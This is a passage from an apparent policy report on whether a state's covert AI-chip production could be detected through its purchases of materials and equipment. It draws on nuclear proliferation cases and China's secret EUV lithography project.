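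Vacuum pumps and valves come from companies such as Edwards of Britain, Ebara of Japan and VAT of Switzerland. A small fab might install a few hundred pumps, but a factory that makes solar panels or coats glass might install as many.

### What the helium shortage showed

Of these materials, helium has had the most severe supply crisis. Fabs use it to cool wafers and to find leaks in vacuum systems, and nothing else works as well for either. Qatar produced 63 million cubic metres in 2025, a third of the world's output (Aris, *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*, 2026). The United States produced 81 million (Fortune, 2026).

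The war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026, and in March Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan, the gas plant that produces Qatar's helium. Seven months later, CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reported that helium spot prices had tripled. EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026) reported that two of the plant's gas-liquefaction units were still out of action in October and faced an outage of three to five years.

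Outsiders could follow the effects on whole countries. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, found that Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. By July, customs data showed that the United States had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. But The Stack's *China's chipmakers are reportedly in triage mode* describes the helium market as so secretive that stock levels are a matter of rumour. If analysts have to guess how much helium a country's known chipmakers hold, they are unlikely to spot one small unknown user.

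By a rough calculation, that user would be very small. *What helium reveals about the next chip shortage* (Nguyen, 2026), a software company's blog post, estimates the cost of helium at about $10 per advanced wafer, or $32,000 for 3,200 wafers a year. Even at a low price of $5 per cubic metre, that would buy only 6,400 cubic metres, about one part in 30,000 of world output. A small fab would use more per wafer than a large one, since its machines need helium even when they are half idle, but the total would still be tiny. For comparison, the University of Chicago laboratory in CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* tops up its magnets with 100 litres of liquid helium every couple of months, or about 450 cubic metres of gas a year. Fourteen such laboratories would use about as much as the fab.

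The low cost of helium per wafer also explains why the shortage hurt chipmakers so little. They use about a fifth of the world's helium and can outbid most other customers. TSMC told investors it expected no near-term effect on its operations, and GlobalFoundries expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin per quarter, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. A covert project could presumably afford the higher price too.

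A shortage can make covert buyers harder to detect in one way and easier in another. When thousands of companies change suppliers and build up stocks, unusual orders become common. If the shortage doubled the share of innocent buyers showing the warning sign in the earlier example, from 5% to 10%, the chance that a flagged buyer was covert would fall from 1.8% to 0.9%. But suppliers who ration helium check their customers' past use. One offered the Chicago laboratory half of what it had used the year before. A new customer has no past use to check, so it may have to explain what it wants the gas for.

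### Ranking the goods

The table ranks the goods by how much an observer would learn from an unfamiliar buyer's order. The quantities are rough yearly needs for a project that prints 3,200 wafers with EUV, except the figure for ArF resist, which assumes 25,800 wafers printed without EUV.

| Item | Main suppliers | Ordinary buyers | Rough need | What an order suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV mirrors | Carl Zeiss SMT, through ASML | Owners of EUV machines | One collector per machine | A working EUV machine |
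| EUV mask blanks | AGC, Hoya | A few mask makers | A few dozen | Preparation for EUV production |
| EUV photoresist | Tokyo Ohka, JSR, Shin-Etsu | EUV fabs, research institutes | 100–240 litres | EUV production or research |
| ArF photoresist | The same firms and Fujifilm | Fabs from about 65 to 7 nm | 3,000–8,000 litres | A fairly modern DUV fab |
| Neon | Gas companies in several countries | DUV fabs, display makers, clinics | Gas for one or a few lasers | DUV lithography of any age |
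| 300 mm wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, GlobalWafers, Siltronic, SK Siltron | All large modern fabs | 3,200 | A chip factory |
| Process gases such as dichlorosilane | Shin-Etsu and others | Processor and memory fabs | Cylinders | A chip factory |
| Vacuum pumps, quartz parts | Edwards, Ebara, VAT; many quartz firms | Fabs, solar and glass factories | Hundreds of pumps when the fab opens | Some kind of industrial plant |
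| Helium | Six large international firms | Hospitals, laboratories, hard-drive makers, fabs | Several thousand cubic metres | Almost nothing |

Only the items in the first three rows have so few innocent buyers that a single order could justify an investigation. Like orders for EUV machines, orders for these items don't distinguish AI chips from phone processors, and they would not reveal a project that uses only DUV machines.

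### Who sees the purchase

If an unknown company orders ArF photoresist from Japan, the supplier knows the exact grade, discusses technical problems with the buyer and can judge whether it runs a real fab. The bank knows the amount and the names on the accounts, but usually not the grade. The shipper knows the weight and delivery address, and customs officers know the tariff code, value and importer's name. If the material needs an export licence, licensing officials also have a statement of its intended use. An intelligence service may be able to combine these records, but only if it can obtain them.

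The supplier's knowledge is the most valuable because it includes technical details that the other records leave out. Suppliers don't always share it, since a salesperson may see no reason to question a customer, and a company may fear losing business if it reports one.

Licensing offices can check more actively. Wasil and colleagues point to Blue Lantern, an American programme that monitors defence exports. Its officials check buyers before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. The check after delivery is the most useful for catching diversion, but it needs access to the place where the goods went, which a government with a secret fab could refuse.

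Banks could also provide evidence of purchases. American rules require them to file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury. Wasil and colleagues cite one report from the early 2010s that helped uncover an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. They suggest that banks could similarly flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and compare them with customs records. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals and found that only two included financial intelligence.

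The bribery case is only partly encouraging for detecting purchases of chip materials. Bribes are the kind of suspicious payment the bank was looking for, but a payment for photoresist is ordinary business, and a $32,000 helium bill would not count as large. Banks have a better chance of spotting purchases of the most expensive machines, although the maker and the licensing office would already know about those sales.

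Detecting a secret programme through its purchases assumes that the people who see them are willing to tell someone outside the buyer's country. A Japanese supplier can report a strange order to the Japanese government, which can tell its allies. Suppliers, banks and customs officers under the hiding state's control have no reason to report anything. China's new deposits on dichlorosilane imports, for instance, give Chinese customs a record of each importer, but foreign governments have no automatic access to it.

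Toyo Keizai's *フォトレジストに露光装置…中国の半導体サプライチェーン〈国産化総力戦〉で日本メーカーが迫られる踏み絵* describes China's effort to bring the whole chip supply chain inside its borders. Progress in photoresist has been uneven. Shanghai Sinyang, a subsidised company, began developing it around 2016 and still sells only modest amounts, for less advanced processes than ArF. Another company, Jiangsu Nata, earned just over 10 million yuan ($1.44 million) from ArF resist in 2024, according to the state-run ECNS's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (2026). That is less than a thousandth of the Chinese photoresist market of about 12.3 billion yuan.

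Market share can mislead here, because a hidden project needs little resist. A domestic industry far too small to replace Japanese imports could still supply one secret production line if its resist were good enough. At an assumed price of $1,000 a litre, Nata's sales came to about 1,400 litres, nearly half of the 3,000 litres in the lower estimate above. ECNS also counts three Chinese companies among the world's 20 largest makers of chip equipment in 2025, up from one in 2022. When a fab buys spare parts from them, no foreign supplier sees the order.

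A state that is friendly with the main suppliers is in a similar position. A fund backed by the Japanese government has owned JSR, which makes EUV resist, since 2024. If Japan joined or tolerated a secret American project, the people who noticed the orders for resist would work for governments that already knew. A rival such as China would have to rely on spies, whistleblowers or a treaty that required suppliers to report to everyone. Purchases are most likely to expose a country that has to import nearly everything from states that distrust it, but such a country is also the least likely to be able to build an advanced fab.

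Export controls can make a chip programme harder to detect. Barnett wants governments to keep the supply chain concentrated, partly because new chips are easier to track when they come from few places. But refusing to sell a material, like refusing to sell chips, gives the buyer a reason to make it at home, where foreign suppliers can no longer observe its purchases. A Japanese trade specialist quoted by Liberty Times expects that any interruption in photoresist supplies could speed up China's efforts to replace them. Denial may still be worthwhile if the home-made substitute takes many years.

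### Are raw materials worth tracking?

Proposals differ on how far back along the supply chain monitoring should go. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes monitoring key materials in its plan for pausing large training runs. Scher and Thiergart consider a system for intelligence agencies and an international body to track everything from raw materials to clean-room components. They think it could take one to three years to set up, and question whether raw materials are specific enough to AI. The later draft treaty that Scher co-wrote would start with high-bandwidth memory, processor dies, packaging and EUV machines.

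The ranking largely supports their doubt. Helium, bromine, wafers and quartz go to so many legitimate users that a global register of purchases would be expensive and produce mostly false alarms. Analysts can also misread an innocent purchase, as American agencies did with Iraq's aluminium tubes before the 2003 war. The doubt doesn't extend to EUV blanks and resist. These are processed goods that a handful of companies sell to very few customers, so tracking them would require little more than those companies' sales records.

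The best counterargument is that weak signs can be combined. Wasil and colleagues compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but the stack may have none that go all the way through. Scher and Thiergart also think modest measures can be useful in combination, and they list AI-relevant raw materials among the things financial investigators could watch. But watching more materials helps little, because the same new factory would explain purchases of all of them. An order for ArF resist, a heat source at a site with no declared factory and several lithography engineers leaving their jobs would be stronger evidence together, since an ordinary business would seldom cause all three.

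Investigators can also look for imports that far exceed what a region's known facilities need, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. Even a common material could then be informative, because regular deliveries of ArF resist to a place with no declared fab would need an explanation. This method works much less well for a country that already has many fabs. Diverting 3,200 wafers a year would change a large fab's materials bill by about 1%, and ordinary changes in waste, yield and product mix could easily hide a difference that small.

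## What secret weapons programmes show about detection through procurement

States have tried to build nuclear weapons in secret since the 1940s, and other states have tried to catch them by watching what they buy. The hardest part of making a bomb is obtaining fissile material, uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope needed, uranium-235, so a programme must enrich the uranium to raise that share. The usual method is to spin uranium gas in thousands of fast centrifuges. These need strong metals, vacuum pumps and precise electronics, which many programmes have had to import.

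The four cases below include a correct inference, an exposure, a miss and a false alarm.

| Case | What the state bought or built | Who noticed | How long after the start | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1951–54 | Lithium for hydrogen bombs | An economist who compared share prices | More than two and a half years | His employer withdrew the paper |
| Libya, mid-1990s to 2003 | A centrifuge plant from a smuggling network | American and British intelligence | Up to eight years before the seizure | Libya gave up its programme |
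| Iraq, 1982–91 | Electromagnetic machines to enrich uranium | A defector, then inspectors | Nine years | Inspectors had the machines destroyed and gained wider powers |
| Iraq, 2001–03 | Aluminium tubes for rockets | American intelligence, which mistook their purpose | Within months of the order | The tubes became an argument for war |

### Lithium and the stock market

In the early 1950s Armen Alchian was an economist at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He wanted to know which metal went into the new hydrogen bomb, but colleagues with access to the secret wouldn't tell him. He listed the likely metals, among them lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, and looked up their producers in a government yearbook. He then asked a stockbroker for the companies' share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's had jumped. Alchian circulated a memo naming lithium,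 and RAND made him withdraw it within days.

The memo no longer exists, but *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) repeated the exercise with prices from the *Wall Street Journal*. In June 1951, the government had agreed to begin producing lithium for possible use in bombs. It first tested a lithium-fuelled bomb in the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954. Lithium Corporation shares rose from $5.125 at the end of 1953 to $8.875 on the last trading day before the test, a gain of 73%. They reached $13.125 three weeks after the test and ended the year at $28.75, up 461% from the end of 1953. Three other metal producers gained between 61% and 64% that year, and the Dow Jones index gained 43%.

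Alchian later recalled the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, all before the test, but in the prices Newhard found, they fell to $3.50 in September 1953 and finished the year slightly lower than they had begun it. Much of the rise that makes lithium stand out came after the test. Investors also had a public hint from *Popular Science*, which had suggested in 1952 that lithium might be "the H Bomb metal". The case is decent evidence that a secret purchase can affect a share price, but weaker evidence that an outsider could have worked out the secret in advance.

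Alchian also had advantages that someone looking for a hidden chip project would lack. He already knew the programme existed and had only a few metals to choose from. Lithium Corporation was a small firm with one main product, so a large government order mattered to its owners. By 1961 the American nuclear programme was taking more than half of lithium production. Newhard left out DuPont, Monsanto and Westinghouse because they were too diversified for one metal to move their shares. A secret fab's few orders would hardly affect a company as large as ASML, and the photoresist maker JSR no longer has publicly traded shares.

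An analyst watching hundreds of chip suppliers would also see some share prices jump by chance. In March 1954, shares in a thallium producer rose 16% and those in a thorium producer rose nearly 20%, though neither metal was the new fuel.

### The Khan network and the ship to Libya

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, bought centrifuge technology for Pakistan's bomb and later sold it to other countries. He made his first major sale, to Iran, in 1987 and reached an agreement with Libya in the mid-1990s, according to openDemocracy. *AQ Khan Redux?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that Libya wanted a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which required about a million parts.

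Khan's associates spread the work across several countries. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that investigators later identified about half a dozen key workshops, each chosen for the parts it could make. The best known was SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering firm owned by a petroleum-services company. The network sent SCOPE's parts through Dubai to Libya. In October 2003 American and British officials had a German ship, the BBC China, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where investigators removed several thousand centrifuge parts. This was SCOPE's fourth shipment.

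Human sources and intercepted messages seem to have mattered more to the seizure than trade monitoring did. Arms Control Wonk's *Urs Tinner* (2006) draws on German press reports and a book by the journalist Ron Suskind to identify the Swiss engineer Urs Tinner as a CIA informant inside the factory. The Washington Times (2004) gives more weight to electronic surveillance of Khan, including an intercept from early October 2003. Officials quoted in HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand* (2003) said the agencies had learned of the cargo in late September. These accounts are compatible, since an agency can use both an informant and intercepts. None of them credits a supplier who reported a strange order.

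There was a paper trail more than a year before the seizure. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* includes a metal dealer's invoice to Tinner at SCOPE from June 2002. But a metal order from an engineering firm that served the oil industry would look ordinary to anyone who didn't know about the centrifuges.

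It is harder to establish when the agencies first knew. Hansen (2011) cites reports that the CIA recruited a Swiss businessman in 2000 to track the network and secretly damaged some of the equipment on its way to buyers. Swiss prosecutors dated Tinner's formal relationship with the CIA to 2003. If the earlier date is right, the agency followed the network for about three years before it stopped the ship, so the date of the seizure overstates how long detection took. A senior American official quoted by Zawya (2004) said that Washington had known about Libya's efforts, which had intensified after 1999.

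The exposure still came before Libya had a working enrichment plant, when much of its equipment was in shipping crates. Libya had been in secret talks with Britain and the United States since March 2003, so the seizure was only one of the reasons it announced that December that it would give up its programme. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that the interception also led to a raid in Johannesburg, where police found a system built to run 1,000 centrifuges. However, the searchers in Taranto missed one container of parts, which stayed on the ship and reached Libya in March 2004, according to inspectors quoted by the Mail & Guardian.

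Alex Bollfrass, a political scientist who compared Cold War intelligence estimates from four countries, reports in Good Authority that assessments of import-heavy programmes were typically less accurate. British and American intelligence watched Khan while he was still buying for Pakistan, yet underestimated Pakistan's progress. Import-heavy programmes may have been harder to judge for other reasons, but the correlation counts against any simple claim that buying abroad reveals a project.

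### The enrichment method nobody was watching for

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium. It relied mainly on calutrons, machines that the United States had built for its wartime bomb project and largely abandoned soon afterwards because they used so much electricity and labour.

A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerates them and sends them through a magnetic field in a vacuum. The field bends their path into a circle with radius

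r = (1/B) × √(2mV/q)

where B is the strength of the field, m the mass of the atom, V the accelerating voltage and q the charge. Atoms of uranium-235 are lighter than those of the more common uranium-238, so their circle is about 0.6% smaller. If the radius is one metre, the two beams are about 1.3 centimetres apart after half a turn, and a separate pocket can catch each one.

Calutrons enrich uranium without centrifuges, using iron, copper, vacuum pumps and large power supplies that many ordinary industries also buy. Much of the science had been public for decades. Western governments watched mainly for centrifuge parts and other goods they associated with a modern programme, and they intercepted some of them. In March 1990 British customs officers seized capacitors suitable for nuclear detonators after an American supplier had reported Iraq's enquiry. The seizure confirmed Iraq's interest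 in a bomb but did not lead anyone to the calutrons.

The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, also missed them. Its inspectors checked the sites that Iraq had declared, while the secret work went on in buildings next door, as Baker recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The calutrons were discovered only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and had to accept inspectors with far wider powers. An Iraqi defector described the programme to American officials in 1991. That June, inspectors followed a convoy and photographed calutron parts on the trucks while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in July.

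By then Iraq had enriched only small amounts of uranium. After invading Kuwait, it planned to take a shortcut by diverting uranium from a reactor under IAEA inspection to a weapon. Baker reports that Iraq dropped the plan after coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed. A state that plans to use AI chips from its own registered data centres would be taking a similar shortcut.

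For chips, the closest parallel to the calutron is a production line that uses only DUV machines. Governments watching for EUV goods would miss it. The Iraqi case also shows that a poor method can be good enough for a state that doesn't need to make a profit. Commercial chipmakers would avoid a process that ruins four dies out of five, but a government that wants a fixed stock of chips might accept it.

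### The aluminium tubes

Early in 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy up to 60,000 tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy. Jordan seized a shipment that summer. United Nations rules barred Iraq from buying such tubes, and the order was alarming because centrifuges can use them as rotors.

CIA analysts concluded that Iraq was restarting its enrichment programme. They pointed to the secrecy of the tube purchase, the high price and the very tight manufacturing tolerances. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes had walls about 3 millimetres thick, too thick for a good rotor, but their diameter of 81 millimetres and their length matched a rocket that Iraq already made. Iraq had bought similar tubes for that rocket in the 1980s.

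In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies adopted the centrifuge explanation in a joint assessment, though the Energy and State departments dissented. IAEA inspectors then visited the rocket factory and examined its records. In March 2003 the agency told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. American investigators who searched the country afterwards also concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

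Secrecy was a poor clue in this case, because a country under sanctions has to hide purchases for ordinary weapons as well. Similarly, in an embargoed chip industry, a Chinese company that buys banned machine parts through a front company may only be making phone processors, so treating every hidden purchase as a sign of a secret AI project would repeat the mistake. The specialists did better because they compared the exact dimensions with both possible products. To make the same kind of comparison for chips, an analyst would need to know the grade of the photoresist or the pattern on the mask, which usually only the supplier and buyer know.

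False alarms on this scale seem to be uncommon in nuclear intelligence. Bollfrass calculates that British and American estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. He calls Iraq in 2003 a major exception. The 90% figure covers all of the agencies' estimates of how nuclear technology was spreading, so it doesn't mean they would find 90% of secret programmes.

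### How agencies use purchase records today

The failure in Iraq led to a new kind of agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and lets it visit more places. States that accept it report their exports of listed nuclear equipment every three months and must confirm imports if the agency asks. After the Khan network came to light, the IAEA also set up a team to study nuclear trade and began asking companies to share suspicious enquiries, including those they had turned down. Refused orders are useful because a buyer who fails with one supplier will often try another, and only someone who hears from both suppliers can see the pattern.

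Purchase records are particularly useful for checking a state's story once a site is under suspicion. After Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007, the IAEA looked into Syria's purchases of barite, a dense mineral that can shield people from radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms. Baker quotes the agency's finding that the shipping documents listed acid filtration as the purpose, and that Syria had stopped further deliveries after the bombing. Because barite is a common industrial mineral, the purchases alone would not have led anyone to the site.

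The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further by requiring Iran to get approval through a UN channel for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. Any purchase of the covered goods outside such a channel is a violation, so an inspector doesn't first have to prove what the goods are for.

National intelligence services combine trade data with reports from spies, intercepted shipments, satellite images and information from allied services, and the IAEA depends heavily on them. Baker counts four states where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear sites. The agency's routine procedures did not provide the main lead in any of them. It investigated in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence services, and in Iraq it had special powers after the war.

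Nobody can say reliably what share of these discoveries began with a human source. Intelligence services rarely reveal where their tips come from, and public accounts can mislead. For example, an Iranian dissident group is widely credited with exposing Iran's first secret sites in 2002, but Baker finds it more convincing that American intelligence had already told the IAEA about them. In the cases above, outsiders exposed two real weapons programmes. An informant helped to reveal one, and a defector helped to reveal the other. These cases suggest that human sources matter, but two are far too few to estimate a percentage.

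Specialists generally rank human sources above other means of detection. The American National Academies call them the surest way to find a hidden store of weapons or nuclear material, and note that even Iraq and North Korea have had high-level defectors. Hansen, a former intelligence official, writes that often only human sources can find out what is happening inside a facility. But human sources can also be wrong or dishonest. Hansen cites "Curve Ball", an informant run by German intelligence, whose claims about Iraqi weapons reached the UN Security Council in 2003 despite serious doubts about his reliability.

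Even good information may not stop a programme. According to a paper published by the CIA, policymakers decided they had no strong way to block the nuclear programmes in North Korea, Israel, India and Pakistan once these were fully under way. All four countries now have nuclear weapons.

### How far the comparison with chips holds

According to Baker, both cases involve equipment with peaceful uses and companies as well as governments, and in both a state might make a major effort to cheat. But fissile material differs from AI chips in several ways that affect detection.

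Inspectors can detect fissile material because it emits radiation and because enrichment leaves uranium particles that they can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Samples from three undeclared locations in Iran contained processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. Chemical traces from a fab might show that someone had made chips there, but not whether they were AI chips or phone processors.

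Weapons-grade material also has very few civilian uses. The IAEA tries to account for amounts as small as 8 kilograms of plutonium, its estimate of the amount needed for one bomb. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100-class chips would be far bulkier, but only about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips. An undeclared enrichment plant is a serious violation, because states seldom have a peaceful reason to hide one, whereas a data centre or fab that no foreign government knows about breaks no international rule today.

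The chip supply chain may be easier to watch than the nuclear one. Baker describes the first as highly concentrated and the second as relatively decentralised. Khan could replace an unwilling supplier with a machine shop in another country, but nobody can replace a supplier of EUV light sources that way. Newer tools may widen this gap. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) argues that advances in hardware, software and AI are shrinking the footprint of weapons programmes and reducing the hands-on expertise they require.

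A chip industry also needs many skilled people, who may talk or whose absence may be noticed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that the United States was probably working on a bomb. But a large workforce does not guarantee exposure. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people at its peak and stayed hidden from the public and from Germany, though not from Soviet spies. Iraq employed thousands on its nuclear programme for years without foreign governments learning about the calutrons.

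A large civilian industry can also make the analyst's job harder. Bollfrass found that intelligence agencies judged larger and more complex nuclear programmes less accurately, especially those that also produced electricity. Collecting more information did not seem to solve the problem, but assessments were more accurate where IAEA inspections were stricter. A country with dozens of ordinary fabs and no inspectors would combine the two conditions in which the agencies did worst.

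The most important difference between nuclear and chip programmes may be speed. The IAEA's original system missed some secret nuclear programmes, but Baker notes that all of them were discovered by outsiders or abandoned by governments before they produced a weapon. This is partly because bombs take so long to build. If outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering a secret project each year, they have a 65% chance of finding it over ten years (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but only a 27% chance over the three years that a modern fab takes to build. A project that diverts finished chips could be ready even sooner. Monitoring purchases might therefore not be enough for chips, even if it worked as well as it did in the nuclear cases.

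### Programmes missing from the record

These comparisons include only programmes that somebody eventually found or admitted to. A programme that a state ended and kept secret is missing from the record, which makes the detection rate look too high. Suppose outsiders exposed 12 of 20 secret programmes, governments later admitted to 4, and 4 remain unknown. Historians would calculate a detection rate of 75% (12 of 16 known programmes), when the true rate was 60% (12 of 20).

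Detection delays look too short for the same reason. With the 10% yearly chance used above, the programmes found in their first ten years would take 4.6 years to find on average. The average for all programmes, including those found later, would be ten years.

Statisticians sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two searches, but this wouldn't work well for secret weapons programmes because the method requires the searches to be independent. Suppose purchase records exposed 10 programmes, human sources exposed 8, and 4 were on both lists. The estimated total would be 10 × 8 / 4, or 20. The two lists together contain 14, so 6 would be missing. In practice, once an informant names a factory, agencies look at its purchases, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimate of missing programmes too low.

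Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes have stayed hidden. First, states want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, and both work better if others know the weapons exist. Of the ten states widely thought to have acquired them, all but Israel and South Africa announced it promptly. Second, new leaders or changed incentives can lead states to disclose past programmes. South Africa, for example, revealed in 1993 that it had built six bombs and dismantled them.

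The first reason is much weaker for AI. A state could use a computing cluster for code-breaking, cyberattacks or weapons research without revealing it, and would often gain more by keeping it secret. The second reason may still apply, but a confession ten years later would come long after the state had used the chips.

The record is also biased in the other direction, towards failures. Bollfrass points out that parliamentary inquiries and journalists investigate intelligence failures, while routine successes stay classified. The tubes are famous because a war followed, but hundreds of other false leads may have ended with a phone call to a supplier. The record also omits governments that decided against a weapons programme because they expected to be caught, which are the cases that would show whether the risk of detection deters anyone.

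## China's secret lithography project and Huawei's factories

China's attempt to build its own EUV machine is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether a state can hide part of a chip supply chain. The government has always been open about wanting to make advanced chips without foreign help, but it kept its main EUV project secret. The first public account, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), relied mainly on two anonymous sources who knew about the project.

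### The laboratory in Shenzhen

A team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025, according to Reuters. The engineers first tried to match the size of ASML's most advanced machines, which are about as big as a school bus. When that failed, they made theirs many times larger to get more power, and it fills nearly a whole factory floor. By December 2025 it could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

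The project depended on former ASML engineers, including Chinese-born ones who had recently retired. In 2019 China began a drive to recruit chip specialists working abroad, offering signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit was given an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Nobody outside the compound was supposed to know what they were building or that they were there.

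The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that concealed the final buyer. It also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, though Canon said it knew of no such reports. About 100 recent graduates take apart components of DUV and EUV machines and try to reassemble them, while a camera at each desk films the work.

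Huawei, a Chinese electronics company that makes phones and AI chips, coordinates a wider network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. It keeps its teams apart so that few employees know the scope of the work. Staff on the chip teams often sleep on site and are not allowed to go home during the working week.

### How close the prototype is to making chips

Jacobs, in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, calls the prototype a nonfunctional patchwork of scavenged parts, whereas Reuters' sources say it runs. Both say it has made no chips, so their disagreement is partly about what counts as working. A machine can generate EUV light but fail to focus it sharply enough to print anything, or print a test pattern but align the layers too poorly to make a chip. If Reuters' sources are right, the Shenzhen machine produces the light, but nobody has published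 measurements showing what else it can do.

The prototype's optics seem to be its main weakness. Chinese researchers have struggled to get mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML. A state institute in Changchun got the machine running by working out how to bring EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. Jacobs adds that the software and the suppliers' shared knowledge are as hard to copy as the hardware.

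ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and customers did not produce commercial chips with EUV until 2019. China's targets allow three to five years to get from a prototype to commercial chips. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks the project is technically feasible and notes that China can learn from existing machines. In July 2026, The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reported that most industry experts considered 2028 unrealistic and thought a fully functional machine could take a decade, but conceded that China was moving faster than they had expected.

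The latest Chinese claim, from October 2026, concerns only a light source. *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, unveiled a prototype with an output of 15 watts. The company says that 90% of its components are Chinese and promises a commercial version in three to five years. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, said that China had caused a similar stir a few years earlier with an ArF lithography machine, but that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

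These experts are judging commercial prospects, and a covert project could use a much worse machine. ASML's models of around 2020 had light sources of about 250 watts. If the number of exposures falls in proportion to the light, a machine that makes 1,000 exposures a day with 250 watts would make 60 with 15 watts. The hidden stock of 100,000 H100-class processors discussed earlier needs 3,200 wafers with 15 EUV exposures each, or 48,000 exposures, which would take 800 days at that rate, a little over two years.

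This estimate is very generous, because it assumes that everything except the light source works as well as ASML's. Still, a country that can't compete with ASML for a decade might be able to run a small secret production line sooner.

### How long the project stayed hidden

Reuters describes the prototype as the result of a six-year government initiative. If the work began with the 2019 recruitment drive, the public didn't know about the project for about six years, including most of a year after the team finished the machine. The public still learned about it at least two years before the earliest date for working chips.

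Nobody has said publicly when foreign intelligence services learned about the Shenzhen project. Dutch intelligence warned in April 2025 that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies, so it was at least aware of the method. The CIA may have followed the Khan network for three years before the public heard of it, and Western agencies could also have kept quiet about Shenzhen.

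ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in the same month that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. The prototype already existed by then. He either didn't know about it or thought it was a long way from being useful, and he may still prove right about the timing.

As far as the public record shows, people who knew about the project exposed it, rather than any supplier, bank or customs office. Some traces of it were already public. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, had moved to a state institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. The Changchun institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website, and auction sites in China listed old ASML equipment. But ordinary research and second-hand trade could explain all of this, and none of it would have led an analyst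 to a working machine in Shenzhen.

Recruitment was visible mainly to the people approached. Two ASML employees in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei had been contacting them since at least 2020. ASML could do little to find out who had accepted, because European privacy laws limit its ability to track former staff. One China watcher quoted in Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) suggested that the Dutch authorities were guilty of a "massive security failure". The authorities clearly failed to stop the knowledge from leaving, but they may have detected recruitment that they could not prevent.

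A government can also benefit when such a project becomes known. Ahn told Jo that China may publicise prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its export restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to pressure on state-funded researchers to show results. Both were talking about announced prototypes. The Shenzhen engineers had orders to keep quiet, so there is little reason to think Beijing planned this leak. But a state breaking a treaty would have a much stronger reason to punish anyone who talked, and its project might stay hidden longer.

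### A phone, a group of fabs and a company with no website

Outsiders have found other parts of China's advanced chip industry in different ways. The table covers whether the same evidence could reveal a secret production line for AI chips.

| What came to light | When | Main evidence | Usefulness against a secret AI chip line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 7 nm-class phone chip | 2023 | A phone on sale to the public | Very low, unless someone obtains a chip |
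| Fabs linked to Huawei | 2023–25 | Industry contacts, company records, satellite images | Good for new buildings, poor for what they make |
| The EUV prototype | 2025 | People with inside knowledge | Good, if insiders are willing to talk |
| Chinese immersion DUV machines | 2026 | An inside source, company and recruitment records | Moderate, if analysts know which company to look for |

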